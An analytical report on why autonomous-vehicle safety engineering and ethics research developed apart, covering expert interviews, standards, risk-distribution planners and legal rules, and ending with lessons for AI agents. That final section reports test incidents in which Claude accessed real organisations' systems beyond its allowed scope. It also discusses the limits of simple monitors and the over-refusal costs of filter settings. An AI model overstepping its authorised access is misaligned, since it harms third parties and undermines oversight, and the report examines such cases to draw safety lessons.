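Public documents contain little information about what individual engineers believe. For *Bearing the weight*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) interviewed 24 experts in Switzerland for about an hour each between March 2022 and February 2023. Nine had worked on autonomous vehicles, either on the decision algorithms or on other parts. Most of the others worked on automation, robotics or traffic control, and some were research leaders, company managers or regulators.

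| View | Experts, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Collision dilemmas are a major ethical challenge | 9 |
| Collision dilemmas are too rare to take seriously | 6 |
| As programmers or designers, they would bear some moral responsibility | 12 |
| Their own moral views would be unsuitable for programming a car's crashes | 8 |
| Developers need an ethical framework or guideline | 17 |
| Ethicists or philosophers should help to write it | 8 |

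More of the engineers called dilemmas a major challenge than dismissed them, and half accepted some responsibility for what the cars do, so their answers do not suggest indifference to ethics. But they did not feel qualified to decide. Only one described having thought systematically about the basis of their moral views, while 11 traced theirs to their upbringing, often to parents or religion. One programmer said they would refuse to program a car for a dilemma without clear guidance.

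Several experts wanted that guidance in a form they already knew. One suggested an industry standard, noting that many safety requirements are already ISO norms. Another warned that long guidelines full of special cases would make the work harder. In effect, they wanted a standard like ISO 26262, with a short list of rules that a committee had already agreed on.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited some participants through other participants. People who agree to spend an hour discussing ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The interviews also took place after 2020, when years of publicity had made the trolley problem familiar throughout the industry.

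The same group then extended the research to other countries. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports on 46 experts, 24 of them in Switzerland and apparently the same people as before. Each considered two cases. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car. If the car stays on course, the crash will kill the person inside, and if it steers onto the pavement, it will kill someone walking there. The interviewers then changed details, for example by adding people, to see whether the experts changed their minds.

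Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, and ten to the rules of the road. One of the ten said that the car should stay on the road even if its passenger died, because the pedestrian had "nothing to do with it". Some of those who would steer towards the smaller group gave the technical reason that a car can predict one person's movements more easily than a crowd's. An engineer may find this the most useful thing anyone said about the case, but a philosopher would consider it irrelevant because a trolley case specifies the outcomes.

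Six more participants gave Milford and colleagues little to analyse, and the paper describes their answers as evasive. One said that the car could steer away from the nearer pedestrian to gain time to stop. Another said that it had more than two options and should decide "based on risk distribution". Neither answer resolves a trolley case, but both are sensible ways to design a car, and Goodall had recommended the second in 2016. The interviews thus reproduced the split between the two communities on a small scale, since some engineers answered a different question from the one the ethicists had asked, and the ethicists recorded this as not answering.

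### The engineers' case against the trolley problem

Koopman and Widen debated these questions with two computing researchers, Benjamin Kuipers and Marilyn Wolf, in *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a roundtable in a magazine for computer professionals. They agreed that the trolley problem was the wrong focus for designing cars, though not all for the same reasons.

Koopman's first reason was that no car could yet perceive a scene as accurately as the trolley problem assumes. His team had tested a common computer vision system that failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests, clothing that was supposed to protect them. He also thought that the trolley problem had drawn attention away from more pressing ethical issues, such as who should decide when a car is safe enough to deploy.

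Kuipers objected to the narrow choice the problem allows. Learner drivers are taught to slow down when they turn into a narrow street, in case something appears. They learn to recognise "upstream decision points", where a small precaution prevents a dilemma later. Kuipers wanted cars to have superhuman skill at this. He accepted that some dilemmas would remain, and wanted the car to minimise deaths and injuries in them while allowing for uncertainty.

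Widen defended the trolley problem as philosophy but thought many articles about autonomous vehicles had mistaken it for a question that needs a real-world answer.

The group disagreed about how soon cars could make the kind of choices the Moral Machine poses. Widen had seen a system that could identify pedestrians and give each one any risk weighting the user chose, and he thought it might one day draw on data from people's phones. Koopman replied that doing this accurately, in real time and in every car was a long way off. He added that if cars gave hospital staff extra protection, other pedestrians would start wearing "safety scrubs".

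Koopman stated the engineering position most clearly. He argued that developers should first prevent the many deaths that involve no difficult moral choice, and that they have plenty of time to consider the others. The investigated crashes support this order, since none involved a dilemma. But the order still involves moral choices at the beginning of the work. Koopman himself raised the problem of detecting wheelchair users, who are rare in training data, and deciding how much to spend on it is one such choice.

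The discussion also suggested that engineers were not a single community. Koopman described four cultures that students have to reconcile: Silicon Valley moves fast and breaks things, the car industry tends to blame the driver, machine-learning researchers are happy with 99% accuracy, and safety engineers want something closer to 99.999999% per mile. Ethicists were not one of the four. Even without having to work with philosophers, safety engineers had trouble getting a hearing from the people who wrote the driving software, as Uber's lack of a safety department shows.

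### Contacts between the fields

The separation was never complete. Goodall, a transport researcher, published on ethics in *Transportation Research Record*, a journal for transport specialists, and in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers. In 2019, the creators of the Moral Machine argued in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* that engineers should care about the ethics of autonomous cars. Engineers could therefore find the ethical arguments in their own professional publications.

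Towards the end of the decade, some researchers set up shared meetings. WAISE, a workshop on safety engineering for AI, first met in 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a long-established computer safety conference. SafeAI followed in 2019 at the main American conference on artificial intelligence. Both workshops included ethics among their topics, but their main purpose was to bring safety engineers and AI researchers together. By then, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the British association in whose newsletter engineers had criticised integrity levels, had a working group on autonomous systems. These meetings are evidence of some contact between the fields, but they came after ISO had written both editions of ISO 26262 and the Moral Machine had collected its data.

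A count of citations or joint papers would measure the separation better than a list of meetings. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied joint papers in two other groups, AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing and related subjects between 2020 and 2025, and then mapped which authors had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

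The two communities in this study differ from the two that studied autonomous vehicles. "AI safety" here means research on problems such as deceptive models and loss of human control, which is close to what AI alignment researchers do. Functional safety engineers seldom publish at these conferences. "AI ethics" here mostly means work on bias, accountability and transparency, not on how a machine should make moral choices. The data also begin in 2020, the last year of the period this report covers.

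The study's evidence is less clear than the 83.1% suggests, even for its own subject. The map includes only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had a record that mixed safety and ethics. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, and Roytburg and Miller emphasise that a few well-connected people therefore hold the fields together. The figure was still 53% when they assigned the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and not from the divide. Their evidence on distance is stronger, because 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

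The study shows that two groups worried about the same technology can remain separate even when they attend some of the same conferences, but it cannot establish that this happened with cars, or for the same reasons.

### Was it a sensible division of labour?

The case for a division of labour is strongest for the dilemmas themselves. A car cannot use a rule for choosing between two pedestrians if it cannot reliably detect one. Engineers who improved perception first therefore lost little by ignoring the philosophers, who could work on their theories in the meantime. Specialisation also has advantages, since a safety engineer who improvises moral theory may do it badly. The eight Swiss experts who distrusted their own moral views understood this, and UL 4600 reflects the same understanding.

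However, a division of labour also needs a handover between the two fields. Engineers had to know how many false alarms to accept to protect a pedestrian, how much room to leave a cyclist and when to stop looking for unknown dangers, while most ethicists were working on whom a car should hit. In 2022 and 2023, after nearly a decade of publications on the ethics of crashing, 17 of the 24 Swiss experts were still asking for a framework. Goodall and Lundgren had pointed to the questions that fell between the two fields, but no institution was responsible for answering them. The Uber car's delay in braking and the Cruise taxi's pulling over both raised questions of this kind.

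Koopman said in the roundtable that designers of traditional systems deal with the easy ethical issues and often pass the hard ones to a human operator. This helps explain the neglect of those hard issues. Safety engineers had long shared ethical decisions with drivers rather than philosophers. Therefore, when the computer took over the driver's decisions, the safety profession had neither a method for making them nor a habit of asking ethicists for one.

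The groups were asking different questions, but this does not explain why so few people on either side moved on to the questions they had in common.

### Training and institutions

Differences in training explain more of the separation. The Swiss experts felt responsible but unprepared, as one would expect of people who had learned control theory but little moral philosophy. Kuipers similarly complained that engineers and managers learn how to maximise a quantity but not how to think carefully about which quantity to choose. Hölzer's missing engineer, Technico, suggests that philosophers had a similar gap in their training.

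Standards and government guidance reinforced the difference. ISO 26262 gave engineers a detailed procedure with no step for asking what the public would accept. Even NHTSA's 2016 guidance, which covered both safety and ethics, listed them as separate items that a company could assign to separate departments. When NHTSA later dropped the ethics item, the safety item needed no changes.

Most of this evidence shows that the groups were separate, and only some of it shows that training or institutions kept them apart. People with different backgrounds do work together when a project requires it, as Koopman and Widen did. The better evidence that training or institutions mattered is that the experts wanted a guideline and help writing it. They therefore considered ethics relevant but did not feel able to write the guideline themselves, and they had nobody to ask and no format in which to receive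 an answer.

### Liability and commercial pressure

Martinho and colleagues concluded that companies were following a "lowest liability risk design strategy". They based this on statements about clear legal rules, data recorders that would speed up investigations, and collision-avoidance software. Some companies went further and promised cars that would never be responsible for a crash. Intel wrote that its system would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the person was running "super-humanly fast". Nissan warned its investors that the spread of autonomous driving might bring carmakers' responsibility into question.

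A legal argument by Wu, which Martinho and colleagues describe, shows why a company might avoid choosing between victims. Suppose a car is heading for a group of people:

- If the company has programmed it to swerve and kill a smaller number, a court may treat this as deliberate targeting and award punitive damages.
- If the car stays on course, more people die, but the company pays only compensation.
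- If the car tries to avoid everyone, the company's liability is lowest, even though the largest number may die if the attempt fails.

The choice with the least legal risk may therefore not be the one expected to save the most lives. Martinho and colleagues think this argument oversimplifies the law, and it shares the trolley problem's artificial set-up. The companies' emphasis on avoiding collisions is consistent with the argument, but any good engineer would try to avoid collisions first, even without having heard of it.

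Nuro, which had no passengers to worry, was the only one of the 29 companies to write about whom or what its vehicle would put first. We would expect this if commercial pressure kept the others from discussing it, although it is a single case. The manufacturers' failure to send NHTSA their letters is weak evidence that they avoided ethics in particular, because they did not report on cybersecurity or crash protection either.

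Liability is therefore a plausible reason why companies did not publicly discuss how a car should choose victims. It is a poor explanation for the behaviour of academic engineers such as Salay or Koopman, who did not sell cars. It also did not stop Mobileye from publishing its rules about fault. Companies seem to have engaged with ethics when it would limit their liability rather than create it.

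### Media and funding

The trolley problem received a lot of attention. One of the Swiss experts complained that it attracted the media but had little relevance in practice, and Koopman called it a distraction. Martinho and colleagues suggest that autonomous vehicles captured the attention of scholars and the media because they seemed to bring a textbook thought experiment to life. In 2023, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues wrote in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* that debates about ethical guidelines still mostly concerned variations on the trolley problem.

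None of this establishes that publicity caused the focus on dilemmas. Philosophers had already argued about the example for decades and would probably have used it even if no journalist had been interested. To test the explanation, a researcher could compare the dates of news stories and grants with the dates of academic papers, or check whether proposals about dilemmas won funding more often than proposals about ordinary driving.

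Publicity could also explain only one side of the separation. It may have kept ethicists working on crashes that engineers considered unrealistic, and given engineers the impression that ethics consisted of such crashes, which would have been a good reason to leave it to others. But the first edition of ISO 26262 appeared a year before Marcus's essay about the school bus, so publicity does not explain why the standard did not cover moral choices made by a car that was working correctly.

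## Rules and methods that join ethics to safety engineering

Some committees and researchers tried to combine ethics and safety engineering. Their work is the best evidence of whether this could be done and what the obstacles were.

### Rules for dilemmas

In September 2016, the same month NHTSA first asked American manufacturers about ethics, Germany's transport ministry convened a commission on automated driving. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge as chair, philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, a computer scientist, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and representatives of motorists and consumers. By June 2017 they had agreed on 20 rules.

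Rule 8 states that a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can standardise or program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. After a crash, a court can excuse a driver who killed one person to save several, but a programmer cannot turn that kind of judgement into a general instruction in advance.

Rule 9 forbids a car to distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Yet it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries, which looks like a form of offsetting. The commission argued that a program which lowers the risk for everyone equally is in each person's interest, as long as nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be.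 Its members did not fully agree on how far this argument goes. The argument would rule out the car that aims for motorcyclists with helmets, because those riders know in advance that the program works against them.

Jean-François Bonnefon of the Moral Machine team chaired the European Commission's expert group, which published 20 recommendations in 2020. According to *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), the group regarded dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have a similar level of protection to other road users. Bonnefon, best known for asking people to choose victims in hypothetical crashes, thus helped to move the official discussion towards the distribution of risk.

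Germany put part of rule 9 into law in 2021. Its act on autonomous driving requires a car to put human life above other interests and, if it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, to give no weight to personal characteristics. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also bans weighing personal characteristics. It adds that a vehicle must not put the protection of people inside it above that of people outside, which removes the commercial incentive to favour passengers. The regulation also suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, a tenth of the rate that Mobileye had assumed for human drivers.

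Other rules set a level of safety and do not address dilemmas. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. United Nations Regulation 157 (2020), which covers Level 3 driving on motorways, forbids the driving system from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026. Its drafts relied on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

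The ban on personal features requires little of engineers, since cars cannot reliably recognise a person's age anyway. It also covers only deliberate weighting, not a network that fails to detect wheelchair users because of its training images. Still, the German commission's members agreed on a short list of limits without agreeing on a moral theory, which undermines the argument that ethics had no place in American guidance because there was no consensus on a framework.

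### Looking for ethical hazards

The British standard BS 8611, published in April 2016, extends hazard analysis to ethics and covers robots in general. Engineers, safety experts, ethicists and philosophers contributed to it, according to FMLink's *BSI standard tackles ethical hazards of robots*. A 2023 edition has replaced it.

Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, describe the definitions, which closely follow those of safety engineering. An ethical harm is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk combines how often people encounter the hazard with how severe it is. The standard lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The analysis has three stages:

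1. Identify the events that might cause harm.
2. Judge how likely and how acceptable the harm is.
3. Decide how to reduce it.

Winfield and Winkle tried ethical risk assessment on an imaginary robot teddy bear and found 13 hazards. They rated the risk that parents would rely on the bear to mind their child as high, and recommended removing the child-minding function. Similar overtrust contributed to the death of the Tesla driver at Williston.

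An analyst could use the same kind of table for a car:

| Ethical hazard | Ethical risk | Mitigation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust in driver assistance | The driver stops watching the road | Monitor the driver's eyes, and slow the car if the driver does not respond | Trials with ordinary drivers |
| A braking threshold that nobody has reviewed | Fewer false alarms for passengers at the expense of pedestrians | Record who chose the threshold and why | Simulations that report harm by type of road user |

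The second row would have applied to Uber's braking delay. The method does not require a trolley case or a moral theory, and a safety engineer would recognise every column.

Its weakness is in the second stage. Winfield and Winkle note that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as overtrust, so rating them high, medium or low is largely a matter of opinion. They advise designers to consult a wide range of users. Manufacturers also had little to gain by using the standard. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article for machine builders, explains that the standard is only guidance and that a company cannot claim to comply with it.

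Similar work has continued outside the car industry. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts structured group methods from safety engineering to find ethical hazards, such as loss of dignity, in home-assistance robots.

### The ethics case

Catherine Menon's earlier work on vehicles includes *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018), which sets out the position of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems. Its central concern is risk transfer. For example, a car might have fewer collisions than a human driver but always hit the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid a crash. This would reduce total harm, but small people would bear a larger share of the remaining harm, and Menon and Alexander argue that the car's makers must justify this explicitly.

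They proposed that engineers choose a "risk profile", a stated policy for balancing one risk against another. Two of their profiles differ in what they make equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cyclists face a risk of 90 and a car's occupants a risk of 50, and that the engineers can remove 40 points in total:

| Profile | Cyclists | Occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Before any improvement | 90 | 50 |
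| Fairness in improvement: reduce each risk by a similar amount | 70 | 30 |
| Fairness in outcome: bring the risks to a similar level | 50 | 50 |

Total risk is 100 under either profile, so a company that reported only the total would hide which profile it chose. A third profile accepts more risk now in return for less later, as when a company deploys imperfect cars early so that they improve sooner. Menon and Alexander would allow this profile only as a refinement of another, with a justification in the safety case.

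The company would then write an "ethics case" alongside its safety case. The top claim is that the vehicle's behaviour is ethically appropriate for where people will use it, and five claims support it:

1. The engineers followed a professional code of conduct.
2. The company has specified the vehicle's ethics adequately, in line with local law and social norms.
3. The design and the decisions about risk preserve the intent of that specification.
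4. The vehicle behaves as the specification requires.
5. The company has looked for conflicts between behaviour and specification, and reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

For example, a taxi company might require its cars to leave cyclists no worse off than human drivers do. It would turn this into a minimum gap for overtaking, measure the gap in tests and then search for exceptions, such as narrow streets where the car passes too closely.

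An ethics case is close to what the Swiss experts wanted, which was ethical guidance in a familiar format. It also covers the ethics of behaviour, which UL 4600 leaves out. The second claim is the hardest to support. Menon and Alexander suggest evidence such as legal documents, standards and records of public consultations. They offered templates for the argument but did not apply them to a real vehicle. Like a safety case, an ethics case is weakened by the fact that the company writes it about its own car.

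### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Hazard analyses and ethics cases list what people should consider, but someone still has to turn the results into steering and braking. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) found this easier than they had expected because control engineers already had mathematical equivalents for two kinds of moral theory.

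In optimal control, a computer compares possible commands and picks those with the lowest cost. For a car that should follow a path smoothly, the cost might be

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here *e* is the car's distance from the intended path at each moment and δ is its steering angle. Raising the weight C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path. Gerdes and Thornton compared this weighing of outcomes to consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it has the best results. A constraint, which excludes a path whatever its benefits, corresponds to a duty.

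They wanted collision avoidance to be a constraint. An engineer could instead penalize hitting a pedestrian a million times more heavily than a sharp turn, but such extreme weights can make the controller's commands erratic, and they obscure the priority of avoiding collisions.

A dilemma then has an exact meaning: no available path satisfies all the constraints. Engineers handle this with "soft" constraints, which hold until there is no solution and then turn into very high costs. The relative costs determine which constraint gives way first. Gerdes and Thornton proposed this order of priority, modelled on Asimov's laws:

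1. Do not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to obey the first rule.
3. Do not hit anything else, unless that is the only way to obey the first two.

The car only has to classify what is in front of it, not predict injuries. This makes the rules practical but can also produce bad results. In the bridge example, the bus is a vehicle and the railing is an object, so a car that followed the ranking literally would drive through the railing. Designers could add a rule against leaving the road if they anticipated the problem.

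Gerdes and Thornton treated traffic laws as costs, because human drivers do. They simulated a car that comes up behind an obstacle blocking its lane, much like Lin's example of the branch:

| Treatment of the lane boundaries | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints on both sides | The car stops and cannot continue |
| A low cost for crossing the centre line, where overtaking is legal | The car passes on the left if nothing is coming |
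| A high cost for crossing the centre line, where visibility is poor | The car can pass on the shoulder if that is safe |

Similar algorithms had already run on test vehicles. Control engineers were therefore routinely using the necessary mathematics while most of the debate about dilemmas was still going on elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that the two fields stayed apart because their questions were too different.

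### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, two vehicle engineers and an ethics researcher, went further and wrote a path planner that calculates the risk to each road user. It repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each one imposes on each person.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only if there is nothing better.
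3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level available.
4. It takes the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

The risk to a person is *R* = *pH*, where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm depends on factors such as mass, speed and angle of impact, and Geisslinger and colleagues fitted their harm model to American data on serious injuries. If a car weighing 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, their formula gives a change in speed of about 48 km/h for the pedestrian and 2 km/h for the car. The planner ignores age and gender, as the German rules require.

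The ethical part of the cost is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights *w* set the importance of four principles:

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | Minimise overall risk | The average risk across all road users |
| J_E | Treat people equally | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| J_M | Protect the worst-off | The greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely |
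| J_R | Responsibility | A discount on the risk of people who create danger, for example by breaking traffic rules |

The discount is never complete, so the car always gives some weight to a jaywalker's safety. In normal driving the planner counts comfort and travel time as well as risk, but if no valid path is left, it counts only risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others that they or other researchers had designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car, and with a standard planner that ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but put others at significantly lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Those two groups still faced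 more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more.

The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar total harm under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle. The results show that the planner reduces risk by its own measure, but not how much harm it would prevent.

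### When total risk and worst risk disagree

The choice between the principles matters even in an ordinary manoeuvre. A car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. It can stay in the middle of its lane and pass close to the cyclist, or move over towards the oncoming car. In this invented example, hitting the cyclist has a harm of 0.8, and a collision between the cars has a harm of 0.4 for each driver. The risks are per million manoeuvres:

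| Person | Pass close | Move over |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Person in the overtaking car | 0 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| Driver of the oncoming car | 0 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| **Total risk** | **8** | **9.6** |
| **Worst individual risk** | **8** | **4** |

A car that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist. A car that limits the largest individual risk moves over, which halves that risk but raises the total by 20%.

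The Munich planner, with equal weights, would also move over. Passing close has a lower average risk (2.7 against 3.2), but moving over has a smaller average difference in risk between people (1.6 against 5.3). The worst possible harm is 0.8 either way, so it does not affect the choice. The planner would pass close only if the weight on equality were less than a seventh of the weight on average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues left the choice of that ratio to "a social consensus" and to studies of what users prefer. They also wanted to allow for individual choice, but the cyclist would have no say in weights set by the car's owner.

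The car can also wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has gone, which lowers the risk to everyone and takes a few seconds longer. A maximum acceptable risk of 3 per million would rule out the other two paths, so the car would have to wait.

### Why average risk is not enough

Another of the German commission's rules requires a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving. Koopman and Widen complain that the industry usually singles out this test and ignores the other limits in the same report.

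Their main counterexample is a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If pedestrians made up 150 of 1,000 deaths before, they would make up 300 of 500 afterwards, a rise from 15% to 60%. The risk balance is positive, yet many people would refuse to call the cars safe. In a second example, total deaths fall but more emergency workers die at the roadside.

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 would not detect either pattern, because they rate hazards one at a time, and a shift of risk between groups appears only across many journeys. Koopman and Widen therefore proposed new definitions. A system would be acceptable if a safety case showed that it met all its "safety constraints", which are limits set by the people the system affects. These might cap net risk or the risk to a particular group. Losses would include indirect ones, such as harm caused when a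 stranded taxi delays a fire engine. Koopman and Widen preferred new definitions to a broad reading of the old ones because companies that only want to comply will choose the reading that is cheapest to follow.

This makes ethical limits part of the definition of safety, so engineers have to deal with them. As in Gerdes and Thornton's approach, duties are constraints and everything else can be optimised, but here the constraints apply to a fleet's record as well as to a single path.

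A utilitarian would object that constraints can lead to more deaths. In the first example, 500 more people die each year if the cars stay off the road until they are safer for pedestrians. The objection is strong if those are the only two choices, but a company can usually restrict where its cars drive or make them slow down near pedestrians, and a constraint gives it a reason to do so. Koopman and Widen do not explain how to choose between conflicting constraints, and they present their definitions as the start of a discussion.

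### Cars without moral reasoning

None of these methods requires a car to understand ethics. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that a car never could, because a computer manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean and nobody can reduce a value such as dignity to a calculation. They reject the tradition of Wallach and Allen, which aimed to build artificial moral agents.

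They still think that designers must regulate what a machine does. Their example is a coffee machine that selects whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but people would rightly call the result discriminatory. Designers should therefore build machines that harm people as little as possible, and do the moral reasoning themselves.

Despite the title, Evans and colleagues then describe a detailed method for unavoidable crashes. Every road user has a claim to safety, and a "valence" strengthens or weakens it according to what society finds acceptable. A "profile" determines how the car balances the claims. One profile minimises total expected harm. Another minimises the largest expected harm, provided everyone else's stays below a danger threshold. These are nearly the same two rules that give different answers in the cyclist case.

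The disagreement with machine ethics is thus mostly about what to call the result, but it matters for responsibility, because if the car has no morals of its own, its makers cannot blame it. The valences are more troubling, because Evans and colleagues allow them to reflect age groups and genders. They give the example of protecting the most vulnerable person unless a child would die. Applying such a rule would conflict with the German act and the EU regulation. They also write that a car makes no critical discriminatory decisions in normal driving, which is hard to reconcile with the cyclist example or with their use of the same weights in normal driving.

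### Duty of care

Gerdes later proposed a simpler answer. With engineers at Ford, he argued that the law already contains the ethics a car needs. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. They derive these principles from American law, in order of priority:

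- The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches it towards one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule if that is necessary to avoid an imminent collision, no lawful action would work and nobody else's safety suffers.
- Otherwise, it obeys every explicit traffic rule.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, it may keep traffic moving as long as the risk is reasonable.

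The second principle comes from the defence of necessity. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The third principle is stricter than Gerdes's earlier view of traffic laws as costs. Many drivers exceed the speed limit, but D'Amato and colleagues found no legal defence for a company that programs its cars to do so.

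If a cyclist swerves into the car's path, the car may cross a double yellow line when the oncoming lane is empty. If a vehicle is coming, the car brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes called this a solution to the trolley problem for cars. A car that always meets its duties will crash only if somebody else breaches theirs, or after an event such as a mechanical failure or a falling tree. It should then resolve the conflict with the person who caused it, "without dragging anybody else into it". The German rule against sacrificing uninvolved people has a similar effect.

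A programmer can implement this without predicting injuries, and it removes many dilemmas, but not all. When a tree falls in front of the car, for example, nobody is at fault, and the car may be unable to keep its duty to two innocent people at once. The principles give neither person priority.

Engineers must also express the duty as a distance. D'Amato and colleagues define an envelope around the car, the smallest distance from others that still counts as reasonable care. They note that the following distance in RSS is considerably larger than the law requires, and that too large an envelope could prevent a feasible evasive action. By setting the envelope's size in metres, engineers would therefore decide how much danger the car may impose on a bystander to save somebody else, which is the question Nyholm and Smids raised about the elderly man on the pavement.

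### Use in real vehicles

None of the works that describe these methods reports their use in a commercial vehicle. RSS comes closest to an exception, because Mobileye designed it for its own products. Gerdes and Thornton's approach ran on test cars, and Geisslinger and colleagues tested theirs in simulation and released the code. In January 2023, Gerdes said that Ford was using the duty of care to draft requirements for automated vehicles, but Argo AI, which Ford had backed to develop driverless taxis, had closed three months earlier.

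The legal rules were applied to cars sooner. In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz obtained German approval under UN Regulation 157 for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorway traffic. The company had to show that the system could avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, but it did not have to state how the system divides risk between its passengers and everyone else.

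## What the split left out that matters for advanced AI

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and code on almost any subject. Companies increasingly run them as *agents*, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own and use tools such as a web browser. Much of what the engineers and the ethicists overlooked about cars matters for these systems too, although some of the remedies do not apply to them.

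### What the engineers overlooked

ISO 26262 excluded harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned. Two sets of incidents show why developers of AI agents cannot exclude it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude, the company's model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

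People disagreed about how much the error explained. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for writing to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive accepted that it could have handled the matter better. An engineer who looked only for malfunctions would agree with the letter, but correcting the configuration still leaves a model that may attack a real system when it has the wrong information about where it is.

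The second case involved no such error. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). SOTIF's question of how a working system can still do harm therefore applies directly to advanced AI.

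The problem of incomplete specifications is worse for general-purpose models. Salay and colleagues could not fully specify a pedestrian, but recognising pedestrians was only one of a car's many functions. Nearly everything an agent does involves giving helpful answers or carrying out instructions sensibly, and nobody can fully specify either. A simple monitor like the one Koopman and Wagner proposed for cars can stop an agent from deleting files, because a programmer can define that action exactly, but it cannot reliably recognise misleading advice.

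Developers of AI models also distribute risk when they set technical thresholds. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, discuss the filters that screen requests to image generators. A filter can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a service receives 100 dangerous requests a day among a million legitimate ones:

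| Filter setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 95 | 10,000 |

In this invented example, the strict setting refuses 600 more legitimate requests for each extra dangerous one it stops. That may be a good trade if the dangerous requests concern a deadly virus and a bad one if they concern rude cartoons. It also matters who gets refused. If most of the legitimate requests came from nurses asking about overdoses, one profession would bear much of the burden of protecting everyone else. An engineer can choose the setting without noticing that it is a moral choice, as with Uber's braking delay.

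### What the ethicists overlooked

Most trolley cases specify exactly what will happen, so they are little help in deciding how to act when your information is wrong. People would easily agree that an AI model should not break into a hospital's computers during a test. But in the misconfigured tests, that rule would have helped only if Claude had recognised that the systems were real.

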